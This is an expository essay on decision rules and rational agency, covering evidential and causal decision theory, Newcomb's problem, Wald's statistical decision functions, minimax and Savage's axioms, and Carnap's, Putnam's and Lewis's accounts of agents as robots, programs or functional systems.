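# Decision rules and the rational agent as a logical or computational system

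## What a decision rule says and three ways to read it

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when the results depend on facts it does not know. A decision rule is a function that assigns an act to each decision problem, or to each body of evidence the agent might receive. The best-known rule is "maximise expected utility". One can use such a rule to judge what somebody did or to work out what to do. Since the 1920s philosophers, economists and computer scientists have also used it to define a rational agent, either as a consistent system of beliefs and preferences or as a machine that runs a certain program. In some theories proposed since 2006, the agent chooses the output of its own algorithm and not just a single physical act. Many decision theorists reject this idea, and much of the dispute concerns two formulas and two imaginary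 cases.

### Acts, states and outcomes

A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl or throw it away. The example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and Buchak's *Decision Theory* uses it to explain Savage's terms. *Acts* are the things the cook can do. *States* are the ways the world might be, for all she knows. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The numbers below are only illustrative.

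| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (utility 6) | no omelette (utility 0) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette (utility 5) | five-egg omelette (utility 5) |

Savage defined an act as a function from states to outcomes, so each row of the table is an act. An act's *expected utility* is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If the cook thinks the egg is rotten with probability 0.1, breaking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. Throwing it away has a certain utility of 5, so she should break it. If the probability is 0.2, the expected utility of breaking it falls to 4.8, and she should throw it away.

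The sum is this simple only because nothing the cook does affects the egg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly holds the probability of passing fixed, when studying would raise it. The sum has to use the probability of an outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and decision theorists have disagreed for half a century about how to interpret that "if".

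In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of o. P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together, divided by the probability of a; it measures how likely o is on the news that the agent does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) has a causal probability in the same place:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

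The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(a) stands for an intervention. One sets the act to a from outside the causal model, cuts it off from its usual causes, and updates only its effects. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), which proposes a rival to both theories, illustrates the difference with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Suppose one learns that a sensible person picked up the $1. She probably had a reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. The two formulas agree in most everyday choices, because whatever is correlated with the act is an effect of it. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

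### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoners

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Let a dollar count as one unit of utility. By EDT's formula the options are worth:

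- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares print 999,000 for EDT's one-box figure, but their own inputs give 990,000.)

According to CDT, the agent's act cannot change what is already in the box. Let p be her probability that the million is there. Intervening on her act does not change p, so taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth exactly 1,000 more, whatever she believes about the prediction.

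Neither calculation contains a mistake. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a rich one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they can concede that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box ahead of time, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. Somebody who has no doubts about the formula can therefore still judge the agent and the act differently.

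The conflict can arise even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) calculated how accurate the prediction must be. If it is right with probability q whichever way the agent chooses, EDT's formula gives 1,000,000q for one box and 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000 for both, so one-boxing has the higher value when q exceeds 0.5005.

Lewis wanted to show that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a common one, the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose that the two are exact psychological twins who reason in the same way and know it. For each twin, the other has the predictor's role. Defecting corresponds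 to taking the extra $1,000, and she gets the million if and only if the other twin cooperates. If she is certain that they will choose alike, EDT's formula gives 1,000,000 for cooperating and 1,000 for defecting. CDT's formula gives defecting a value 1,000 higher than cooperating, whatever she expects her twin to do.

*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) reports an objection to treating the two problems as one, which is that Lewis neglected differences in what the agents know. But one step of Lewis's argument does not depend on the two problems being the same. He observed that the best way to predict what a person will do is to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and watch. The replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, provided that it corresponded to the person in the right way. Explaining this correspondence requires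 some terms from the theory of computation.

### Functions, algorithms and implementations

In an example again from Yudkowsky and Soares, two calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, both add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336. The *function* they compute is a mapping from inputs to outputs, here from each pair of numbers to their sum, and it includes no steps. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step method of getting from the input to the output, and the two calculators may use different ones. One might add decimal digits column by column, while the other converts the numbers to binary, adds them and converts back. An *implementation* is a physical process that carries out the steps, in silicon or with cogs. Someone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, although no signal passes between them. She can't be certain, because a cosmic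 ray may have struck a circuit.

Two abstract machines make the idea of an algorithm exact. A finite automaton has a fixed, finite number of internal states and a table that lists the next state and the output for each state and input symbol. Its only memory is its current state. An automaton with two states, "carry" and "no carry", can add binary numbers of any length if it receives their digits in pairs from the right. But no finite automaton can multiply numbers of arbitrary length, because the intermediate results outgrow any fixed memory. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, also has an unlimited tape. A head reads one square of the tape at a time, and the table gives, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Most computer scientists accept the thesis that every step-by-step method can be carried out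 by some Turing machine.

A decision rule is a function in just this sense. Give the EDT formula an agent's probabilities, her utilities and her available acts, and it returns the act with the highest sum. Nothing in that mapping settles how an agent gets to the act. One might compute every sum, another might look the answer up in a long table, and yet another might follow habits that happen to yield the same act in every problem it meets. They all fit the rule, and only one of them does the calculation. (Philosophers also dispute when a physical system counts as running one algorithm and not another.)

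### A standard, a procedure or a description

Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can read EDT's formula as a constraint on probabilities, as advice on how to imagine the results of an act, or as an algorithm that a person could follow and an engineer could build into a machine. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes between using decision theory to guide one's own acts, to assess other people's, and to explain and predict behaviour. What a rule has to do with the nature of an agent depends on whether the rule is read as a standard for judging acts, a procedure to follow, or a description of the agent.

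A decision rule read as a standard sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, regardless of how the agent arrived at them. Someone who picks the best act by tossing a coin has chosen permissibly. *Duty and Doubt*, an article on decision theory for non-consequentialist ethics, says that the aim of decision theory, except in special cases, is a criterion of subjective permissibility and not a usable method. To defend a rule as a standard, one has to show that it sorts acts correctly, either by deriving it from plausible conditions on preference or by testing it on cases such as Newcomb's problem.

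A procedure has to be something the agent can carry out with the information and time she has. A good standard may fail this test badly. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody could maximise over all possible acts using a model of the world at realistic scale. Bermúdez has an objection of principle, which Buchak (2009) explains in her review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. An agent can deliberate only with considerations available to her, whereas an assessor may also fault how she framed the problem, for example if she missed an option. Bermúdez concludes that no version of decision theory can fill all the roles at once, and then argues that the roles are inseparable, so no version can fill any of them. Buchak finds the first conclusion mostly convincing but resists the second, since a theory might assess acts without being any use in deliberation. She seems right, but a defender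 of a rule as a procedure then needs a separate argument that people who follow the rule do better, even counting the effort it takes, than they would by an easier method.

As a description, a rule says what sort of thing a rational agent is, and this reading has a logical and a computational version.

The logical version treats the agent as a consistent system of attitudes. Savage compared his axioms with the principles of logic and said their main use was "to police my own decisions for consistency" (quoted in Sugden 1991, *Rational Choice*). Donald Davidson and David Lewis turned this standard into a description of agents. On their view, to interpret someone as acting at all is to find beliefs and desires given which her acts maximise expected utility. But people break this rule. Buchak suggests that the interpreter look for the nearest consistent set of preferences and count departures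 from it as lapses. For example, if a woman nearly always takes an umbrella when rain is likely but once leaves it at home, the interpreter would count that one occasion as a lapse.

The fit must not be too easy to achieve, though. Buchak borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering to home because he does not want to be a coward. No assignment of utilities fits these circular preferences. But the circle disappears if "home, when he could have gone climbing" counts as a different outcome from "home, when he could have gone to Rome". If interpreters may redescribe outcomes as finely as they please, everybody always maximises expected utility, and the description rules out no pattern of preferences.

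An agent's preferences may also be too incomplete for a decision rule to describe. Sugden imagines Jane, who must choose between a sure £10 and £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times running. She cannot say which she prefers. If the sure sum rises to £10.01, she still cannot say, although she certainly prefers £10.01 to £10. If her hesitation were indifference, she would have to be indifferent between those two sums as well. Her desires do not settle the choice, and Sugden sees nothing irrational in that. So anyone who uses the rule to describe agents has to show that their attitudes are complete and consistent enough to fit it, while limiting redescription enough that they could fail to fit.

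A descriptive reading also has to specify what probabilities and utilities describe. Economists tend to treat them as a summary of choices, while philosophers tend to treat them as real states of mind. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the philosophers' view for descriptive work. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists about preference, even when the aim is to explain choices by beliefs and desires. If the economists are right, a rule that fits an agent's choices well reveals rather little about what goes on inside the agent.

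A more demanding form of the logical version treats the agent as a system that derives conclusions and acts on them. Beyond requiring consistency, one has to specify the premises and rules of inference and explain how a derived sentence about what to do leads the agent to do it.

On the computational version, the agent is a program. A defender of this version needs some fact about the physical system that makes it run this program, and needs the program to carry out the rule, not merely agree with it in the cases examined so far. She must also show that this bears on what the agent should do, which the twin case shows does not follow automatically from the first two. Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results wherever that function is computed. Her twin computes it too, so she cooperates.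 But Lewis had already accepted that a replica of him might be a pattern of bits, and he still took the thousand, reasoning that he would get the million or not regardless of his choice. Someone can likewise accept that an agent is a program with a copy in the next room and still defect. To persuade someone like Lewis, a defender would have to argue that the agent chooses the program's output, not the act of the one body in this room.

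## Decision rules as plans fixed in advance, 1926 to 1954

The idea of choosing a whole rule rather than a single act is older than the theories about programs and predictors. It comes from the study of parlour games and from statistics, where people wanted to decide in advance how to respond to cards or measurements they had not yet seen. By 1954 the idea had a thorough mathematical theory, but its founders meant different things by a rule, and only some of them intended it to describe an agent.

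### Ramsey on partial belief and habit

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sought a logic for beliefs that fall short of certainty. He proposed to measure such a belief by how a person would act on it. In his example, he is on a road he thinks is probably the right one and sees someone across the fields who could tell him. The surer he is of the road, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f the disadvantage of the longest walk he would accept. If p is his degree of belief that he is on the right road, carrying on is worth pr + (1 − p)w to him, and asking is worth r − f. At the longest walk he would accept, the two options are worth the same, so p = 1 − f/(r − w). If the right place is worth 10 more than the wrong one and f is 2, then p is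 0.8.

The method assumes that people do what they think will best get them what they want. Ramsey offered this as rough but useful psychology. He then argued that consistent degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, because somebody who breaks the laws will accept bets that together lose her money whatever happens. For example, if she is 60% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't, she will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for another that pays £1 if it doesn't, and she will lose 20p either way. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. This is close to the logical version of the descriptive reading, in which the agent is a consistent system of attitudes.

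But consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong, and at the end of the 1926 essay Ramsey turned to the habits that produce them. Suppose a man who sees a yellow toadstool always concludes, with some degree of confidence, that it is unwholesome. Ramsey thought the best degree of confidence is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. He was judging the habit over all the yellow toadstools the man might meet, so a single harmless one does not count against it. Ramsey believed the mind works largely by such habits, so here a rule does describe the thinker. However, he treated the rule as something to praise or blame, not as something the thinker picks from a list.

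### Strategies and decision functions

John von Neumann's 1928 paper on parlour games treated a player's decision rule as something she chooses before play begins. In a game such as poker, a player moves several times and knows more at each move. Von Neumann replaced these moves with the choice of a *strategy*, a complete plan that fixes a move for every situation in which she might have to act, given what she would know there. Once every player has chosen a strategy, a clerk could play the game out for them. Any game therefore reduces to one in which each player makes a single choice without knowing the others' choices.

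In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a player loses no freedom by fixing her plan in advance, because the plan can make each move depend on everything she would know at the time. Her only extra burden is the mental work of preparing for every eventuality, and they called this "an innocuous assumption within the confines of a mathematical analysis". The burden grows fast with the number of signals she might receive. If she has two possible moves after each signal, ten possible signals give her 1,024 strategies, and twenty give her more than a million.

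Statisticians reached a similar idea through work on testing hypotheses. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wrote in 1933 that one can look for "rules to govern our behaviour" that will not lead to error too often in the long run, without hoping to learn whether each separate hypothesis is true. Neyman called adopting such a rule "inductive behaviour", in contrast to inductive reasoning. For example, an inspector might reject every batch of light bulbs in which more than two of a sample of fifty are faulty. She can follow this rule without forming an opinion about any particular batch, and one judges the rule by how often it leads to a wrong decision.

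Abraham Wald built the general theory. The decision functions in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950) cover the design of an experiment as well as the final decision. For each set of observations made so far, a decision function specifies either which observations to make next or a final act. For instance, an inspector with a large consignment of goods could test four items, accept or reject the consignment at once if the result is clear, and otherwise test five more. Wald used Neyman's phrase for adopting a decision function, reasoning that the function determines the whole procedure.

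To compare these rules he needed a measure of how well each one does. Let d be a decision function that returns the act d(x) after the observation x, and let L(s, a) be the loss from act a in state s. The *risk* of d in state s is its expected loss there:

R(s, d) = Σ P(x | s) × L(s, d(x))

The sum runs over the possible observations. Wald also adds the expected cost of making the observations, which this formula omits. One rule is *uniformly better* than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule is uniformly better.

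In one of Wald's examples, an experimenter takes nine measurements to find out whether an unknown quantity is positive or negative. The measurements are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation 1. She could decide by the sign of their average or of their median. If the true value is 0.5, Wald's formulas give an error rate of about 7% for the average and 11% for the median. The average has the lower risk at every true value for which a mistake carries a loss, so she can prefer it without any opinion about the true value.

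Most choices between rules are harder, because each rule has the lower risk in some state. Wald considered two ways to settle them. A *Bayes* rule has the lowest average risk, with the states weighted by the probabilities the experimenter gives them before observing anything. A *minimax* rule has the lowest maximum risk. Wald thought minimax generally reasonable when the experimenter has no such prior probabilities, which he believed was common. He modelled the problem as a game in which Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the rule. He found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to hurt the experimenter, though he conceded that one can hardly say it does.

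### Minimax before and after a signal

A small example brings out a difficulty with this advice. There are two states and three acts, with these losses:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | 0 | 10 |
| Act b | 10 | 0 |
| Act c | 4 | 4 |

Before acting, the agent receives a signal that names the true state with probability 0.9 and the other state with probability 0.1. A rule assigns an act to each signal, so there are nine rules. These six are worth considering:

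| After signal 1 | After signal 2 | Risk in state 1 | Risk in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 | 1 |
| c | c | 4 | 4 |
| a | c | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| c | b | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| a | a | 0 | 10 |
| b | b | 10 | 0 |

The other three rules each have a risk of at least 9 in one of the two states. An agent who chooses her rule in advance by minimax will follow the signal, because that rule has the lowest maximum risk, 1. Tossing a coin to choose between rules would not lower her maximum risk, because every rule's risks in the two states average at least 1.

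Suppose that signal 1 arrives and she applies minimax again to the table of losses. Acts a and b could each lose 10, while c always loses 4, so she picks c. She would do the same after signal 2. She is therefore following the rule "c whatever the signal", which has a risk of 4 in both states. The rule she chose beforehand is uniformly better, so her conduct is inadmissible by Wald's test.

Remembering the signal does not change her choice if she began with no view at all about the states. Suppose she treats every prior probability strictly between 0 and 1 as possible and updates each one on the signal. A sufficiently low prior for state 1 stays low even after signal 1, so her updated probabilities still cover the whole range. The expected loss of a can still be arbitrarily close to 10, and she still picks c.

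A Bayesian who starts with even odds has no such trouble. Beforehand, following the signal has an average risk of 1, the lowest of the nine. When signal 1 arrives, her probability for state 1 rises to 0.9, so a has an expected loss of 1, b of 9 and c of 4. She picks a, as she planned, and after signal 2 she picks b. The agreement does not depend on even odds, because the average risk of any rule can be rearranged:

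Σ P(s) × R(s, d) = Σ P(x) × [Σ P(s | x) × L(s, d(x))]

The sum on the left runs over states. The outer sum on the right runs over signals, and the bracket contains the expected loss of the act the agent would take after signal x. Each act appears in only one bracket, so if she minimizes each bracket when its signal comes, she also minimizes the total. For example, an agent whose prior probability for state 1 is 0.1 would plan to pick c after signal 1 and b after signal 2. If signal 1 then arrives, she thinks the states equally likely and still prefers c. A maximum cannot be split into separate terms for each signal in this way.

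Wald's experimenter adopts her rule once, so she never faces the reversal. A defender of minimax can insist that she stick to the rule. But then her reason for picking *a* after signal 1 is that she planned to, since *a* is no longer the minimax choice.

### Savage and Milnor on consistent preference

Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) rules out the reversal with an axiom. Sugden describes the book as the culmination of an effort economists began in the 1930s to base the theory of choice on rationality alone and drop the psychology of pleasure and pain. Savage took from Ramsey the idea of defining probabilities by preferences between gambles, and from von Neumann and Morgenstern the derivation of expected utility from axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, she prefers acts as though she had probabilities and utilities and ranked the acts by expected utility.

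The stepwise minimaxer violates an axiom called the *sure-thing principle*. Savage introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy now. The stepwise minimaxer prefers "c whatever the signal" once she has signal 1, and also once she has signal 2, yet before she has either signal she prefers to follow the signal.

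Sugden doubts that axioms like Savage's follow from the view that reason only finds means to ends, which he traces to David Hume. In Hume's view, a desire cannot be unreasonable in itself, so anyone who calls a pattern of preferences irrational has to find a false or inconsistent belief behind it. This objection seems to me weaker against the sure-thing principle than against the demand for complete preferences.

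The stepwise minimaxer fails by the standard of her own desires, because she has a risk of 4 in both states when she could have had 1. But a minimaxer who keeps to her plan avoids this loss, so the example does not show that everyone must have prior probabilities.

The mathematician John Milnor compared the rival criteria by the axioms each satisfies. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951) treats a decision as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. If each row lists the risks of a decision function, the criteria rank whole rules. The version he published in 1954 covers four criteria. Laplace's criterion gives every state the same probability. Wald's criterion is minimax. Leonid Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst results. Savage's criterion minimises the greatest *regret*, which is the difference between an option's loss in a state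 and the lowest loss possible in that state.

Applied to the bare losses of a, b and c, the criteria of Laplace, Wald and Savage all favour c, but each conflicts with a condition that looks harmless:

- Adding the same loss to every act in one state should not change the ranking. If every act loses 10 more in state 2, minimax favours b, whose worst loss is 10, over c, whose worst loss is now 14.
- Listing a state twice should not change it either. If state 1 appears as two identical states, Laplace's average for a falls from 5 to 3.3, and a overtakes c.
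- A new option should not reverse the order of the old ones. Add an act that gains 8 in state 1 and loses 12 in state 2. The greatest regret is now 10 for a and 12 for c, so a overtakes c, although the new act is not itself the best.

Milnor showed that no criterion meets all the conditions on his list. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had used axioms to characterise his own criterion before Milnor's paper appeared, and credited them to a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff.

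### One player as several agents

A player chooses her whole plan in advance but carries it out one move at a time. Harold Kuhn described this exactly in a 1953 paper on games with several moves. In his account, a strategy assigns one move to each *information set*, which is a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart when she has to move. Kuhn pictured the player as a team of agents, one for each information set. In 1975 Reinhard Selten turned these agents into separate players who all receive the original player's payoff.

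Treating one person as a separate agent at each decision can lead to a worse result than choosing a whole plan. Suppose a buyer orders a bolt on Monday and a nut on Tuesday, and by Tuesday has forgotten which bolt she ordered. A metric pair is worth 2 to her, an imperial pair 1, and a mismatched pair nothing. If she chooses a whole plan, she orders metric both times. But if the Monday agent and the Tuesday agent each expect the other to order imperial, neither can do better by switching alone, so both order imperial and she gets a pair worth 1.

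Kuhn proved that a player who always remembers what she knew and did can achieve as much by randomising separately at each information set as by randomising over whole plans. This does not hold for the forgetful buyer. If she tosses one coin to choose between two metric orders and two imperial ones, the parts always match, but if she tosses a coin each day, they match only half the time.

Selten still had a good reason to divide the player into agents. A shopkeeper may plan to start a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door. If the threat keeps the rival away, the plan costs nothing and looks excellent as a whole. But if the rival did open, the shopkeeper would not want to carry it out. Selten supposed that every agent makes mistakes with some small probability, so that play can reach every information set. He kept only the plans that remain best for each agent as the mistakes become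 rarer, which rules out the shopkeeper's threat.

### Rules that nobody reads or copies

Wald's risk measures a complete rule, including its responses to signals that never arrive. This anticipates the later updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent chooses the policy that is best by her beliefs before any observation. But in Wald's formula, a rule affects the loss only through the act it returns for the signal that arrives. The experimenter's choice of rule does not change the chances of the signals or the loss from each act. In his game against Nature, each side chooses "in complete ignorance of the other", a condition that Newcomb's predictor violates.

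Suppose the example changes so that a rival reads the agent's rule in advance and adds 5 to her loss after signal 2, unless the rule returns c after signal 1. With even prior odds, following the signal now has an average loss of 3.5. The rule "c after signal 1, b after signal 2" has an average loss of 2.5, the lowest of the nine. Yet if signal 1 arrives, c has an expected loss of 4 and a has an expected loss of 1. The act after signal 1 now affects the bracket for signal 2, so the Bayesian can no longer minimise the brackets one at a time. Her best plan requires c after signal 1, but her best act once that signal arrives is a. Wald's theory gives no reason to prefer the plan or the act, because he did not consider such a rival.

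The chooser is also missing from the model. Wald's states are hypotheses about what produces the observations, and none of them describes the experimenter or how she comes to adopt a rule. Savage's agent likewise chooses among her acts from outside the model. This simplification is sensible for a statistician testing light bulbs, because nothing she is testing duplicates her reasoning. But it leaves no way to represent a twin in the next room who goes through the same reasoning.

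These theories also leave out the time and effort that thinking takes. Wald penalizes the experimenter for each observation but not for the calculation needed to decide what to do with it. Savage acknowledged that this was unrealistic. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and built his theory on the first. Taken to its limit, that proverb requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, and thought people could not fully meet it even when planning a picnic or playing chess. He recommended applying the theory to small, self-contained problems, but admitted he could give no general rule for identifying them.

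## The agent as a machine with preferences and limited time, 1955 to 1995

Savage's theory requires an agent with probabilities and preferences, but it does not describe how she comes to have them or how long she takes to use them. From the mid-1950s, several philosophers, economists and computer scientists tried to fill these gaps by treating the agent as a mechanism. Some asked what a robot would need built into it to reason well. Others started from the fact that real agents have limited time to choose.

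### Carnap's robot

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent most of his last three decades on inductive logic, a theory of how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. In "The Aim of Inductive Logic" (1962) he wrote that its purpose was to help an agent make decisions by guiding her choice of the probabilities she uses to calculate expected utilities. Since people reason imperfectly, Carnap suggested considering how to design a robot with sense organs, a perfect memory and the ability to act. The rules that suit the robot could then serve as advice for people, as far as their abilities allow.

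Carnap distinguished an agent's *credence*, her degree of belief at a given moment, from her *credibility function*, which fixes the credence she would have after any evidence. Suppose one person has seen mostly black balls drawn from an urn and another has seen mostly white ones, and both have credence 2/3 that the next ball will be white. Only the second person is reasonable. Carnap compared this with moral judgement, in which we consider a person's character as well as single acts. Once the designer has fixed the credibility function, the robot maximises expected utility using the credences the function gives for everything the robot has observed. The decision rule is therefore permanent and covers evidence the robot has not yet received.

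Carnap set four requirements for the robot. Its credences must obey the laws of probability. At the start, it must not give probability zero to anything possible. It must change its credences only by conditioning on what it observes, so hopes and fears have no influence. And before it has any evidence, it must treat all individuals alike.

These requirements still allow very different robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates Carnap's method with one property and four individuals, which could be four balls that are each black or not. There are 16 possible combinations. A robot that gives each combination probability 1/16 meets all four requirements but never learns from experience. However many black balls it sees, it gives probability 1/2 to the next one being black. The function Carnap singled out in 1950 instead gives probability 1/5 to each possible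 *number* of black balls, from none to four, and divides this equally among the combinations with that number. The probability that the first two balls are black is then 1/3, and the probability that the first three are is 1/4. So after two black balls, a robot using this function gives a third probability 1/4 ÷ 1/3 = 3/4. In general, if k of the first n balls were black, the probability that the next is black is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

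Carnap hoped that further requirements would narrow the choice, perhaps to a single function, but he did not claim that they would.

### A sequence that defeats the robot

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no design of this kind could be the best possible. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam saw the task of inductive logic as building a "universal learning machine". Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect any pattern that a computer program could generate. Putnam proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

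Suppose the robot reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and computes, before each symbol, the probability that the next one is 1. Another program can generate the sequence by running the robot's own program and choosing 0 whenever that probability is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The robot then never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2.

If the robot uses the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of 1s among the n symbols so far, the construction produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The robot's probability for 1 starts at 1/2, so the first symbol is 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, so the third symbol is 1. If the robot bets on 1 when its probability for 1 is above 1/2 and on 0 otherwise, it loses every bet, even though the pattern is easy to see. The designer could add a test for alternation, but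 the improved robot would still run a program, so the same construction would produce another sequence that defeats it.

Carnap replied that his published methods did not deal with ordered sequences. His robot treats all individuals alike, so it ignores their order. For ordered sequences he would consider only "laws of finite span", under which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. A robot built for such laws could learn to expect alternation, but not Putnam's example of a law that puts red at every prime-numbered position. Carnap thought no physicist would take that law seriously. Even if he was right, his restriction means that the designer decides in advance what kinds of regularity the robot can find, and Putnam proved that every computable robot will miss some.

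Putnam thought scientists had a better method. They propose hypotheses over time and at each moment accept the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept and keep it. Sterkenburg agrees with earlier critics that this comparison is unfair. No program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else, so Putnam's method needs hypotheses supplied from outside. A Bayesian robot given the same hypotheses could assign each some initial probability, and it too would settle on the true one. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer Putnam's method to Carnap's, though the proof that no program can learn every computable pattern still stands.

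Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin weakened the demand. They defined a probability function that averages over a very large class of programs, including some that stop producing output. It learns every computable pattern, but no program can compute it exactly. A program can only approach its values from below, and cannot determine how close it has come. Sterkenburg argues that even this does not yield a universal learning machine, because a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and a program cannot in general approach the ratio from below. Putnam's construction therefore applies again.

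If a rational agent is a program, it cannot learn successfully in every computable world, so one can only ask which program does best in a given class of worlds. Carnap could give another answer, because he held that rationality, unlike success, does not depend on circumstances. On his view, a robot could lose every bet against a perverse sequence and still be rational. But then a designer cannot choose between two robots that both meet the requirements by asking which does better in the actual world.

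### Belief and desire as functional states

Putnam also used machines to explain what mental states are. In 1960 he offered only an analogy between minds and Turing machines. According to *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (Piccinini, 2004), he still denied that a person's mental states form a closed causal system, as a machine's states do. Two years later, *The mental life of some machines* (reprinted as Putnam, 1975) used a machine to examine the notions of preferring, believing and feeling. He soon went further and proposed that being in pain *is* a functional state of the whole organism.

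The proposal, set out by Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, uses a *probabilistic automaton*. This resembles a Turing machine, except that it has sensory inputs and motor outputs, and a given state and input may lead to various next states with fixed probabilities. Its *machine table* lists these probabilities. Here is a made-up table for a very simple animal:

| State | Food in sight | No food in sight |
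|---|---|---|
| S1 | eat; go to S2 (probability 0.9) or stay in S1 (0.1) | search; stay in S1 |
| S2 | rest; stay in S2 | rest; go to S1 (0.2) or stay in S2 (0.8) |

State S1 works rather like hunger, though the table contains nothing about nerves or chemistry. In Putnam's terms, a *Description* of a system is a true statement that the system has states related as in a given table. The table is the system's *Functional Organization* relative to that Description, and the system's state at a given time is its *Total State*.

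On this hypothesis, an organism that can feel pain has a certain kind of Description, and it is in pain exactly when it receives certain inputs. Putnam added that none of its parts may separately have such a Description, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single thing that feels pain. He admitted that he could not fully specify the right kind of Description, but he thought it must include something like a "preference function", which ranks the painful inputs very low, and something like an "inductive logic", which lets the organism learn from experience. Carnap's designer has to supply two similar things.

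Putnam's main argument was that very different bodies can share a Functional Organization. An octopus can surely feel pain, though its brain may have no physical state in common with a human brain in pain. He thought it more likely that the two share a functional state. The argument supports describing an agent by its organization, but it leaves open whether the agent maximises expected utility. What looks like a preference function may be a crude ranking, and an organism may learn without obeying the laws of probability. Putnam also conceded that being a probabilistic automaton is an empty requirement by itself, since everything is one under some Description.

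Piccinini separates two claims that philosophers often treated as one. Functionalism holds that a mental state is the state it is because of its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Computationalism holds that these relations are computational. One can accept either without the other, so a person may have beliefs and desires because of how her states interact even if she is not running a program.

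Lewis held this non-computational kind of functionalism and gave decision theory a central place in it. He thought that the theory, without its technical refinements, only organizes what everyone knows about belief, desire and choice. To define mental terms, he would write this common knowledge as one long sentence and replace each mental term with a variable. For instance, if a man has a state X, usually caused by seeing a full jug in the kitchen, and a state Y, usually caused by going without water, and together they make him walk to the kitchen, then X is his belief that there is water there and Y is his desire to drink. Neither state leads to any particular act on its own, so one has to define them together. Ramsey's traveller shows how the definition could include degrees of belief, since for fixed stakes he will walk less far to ask the way if he is surer of the road.

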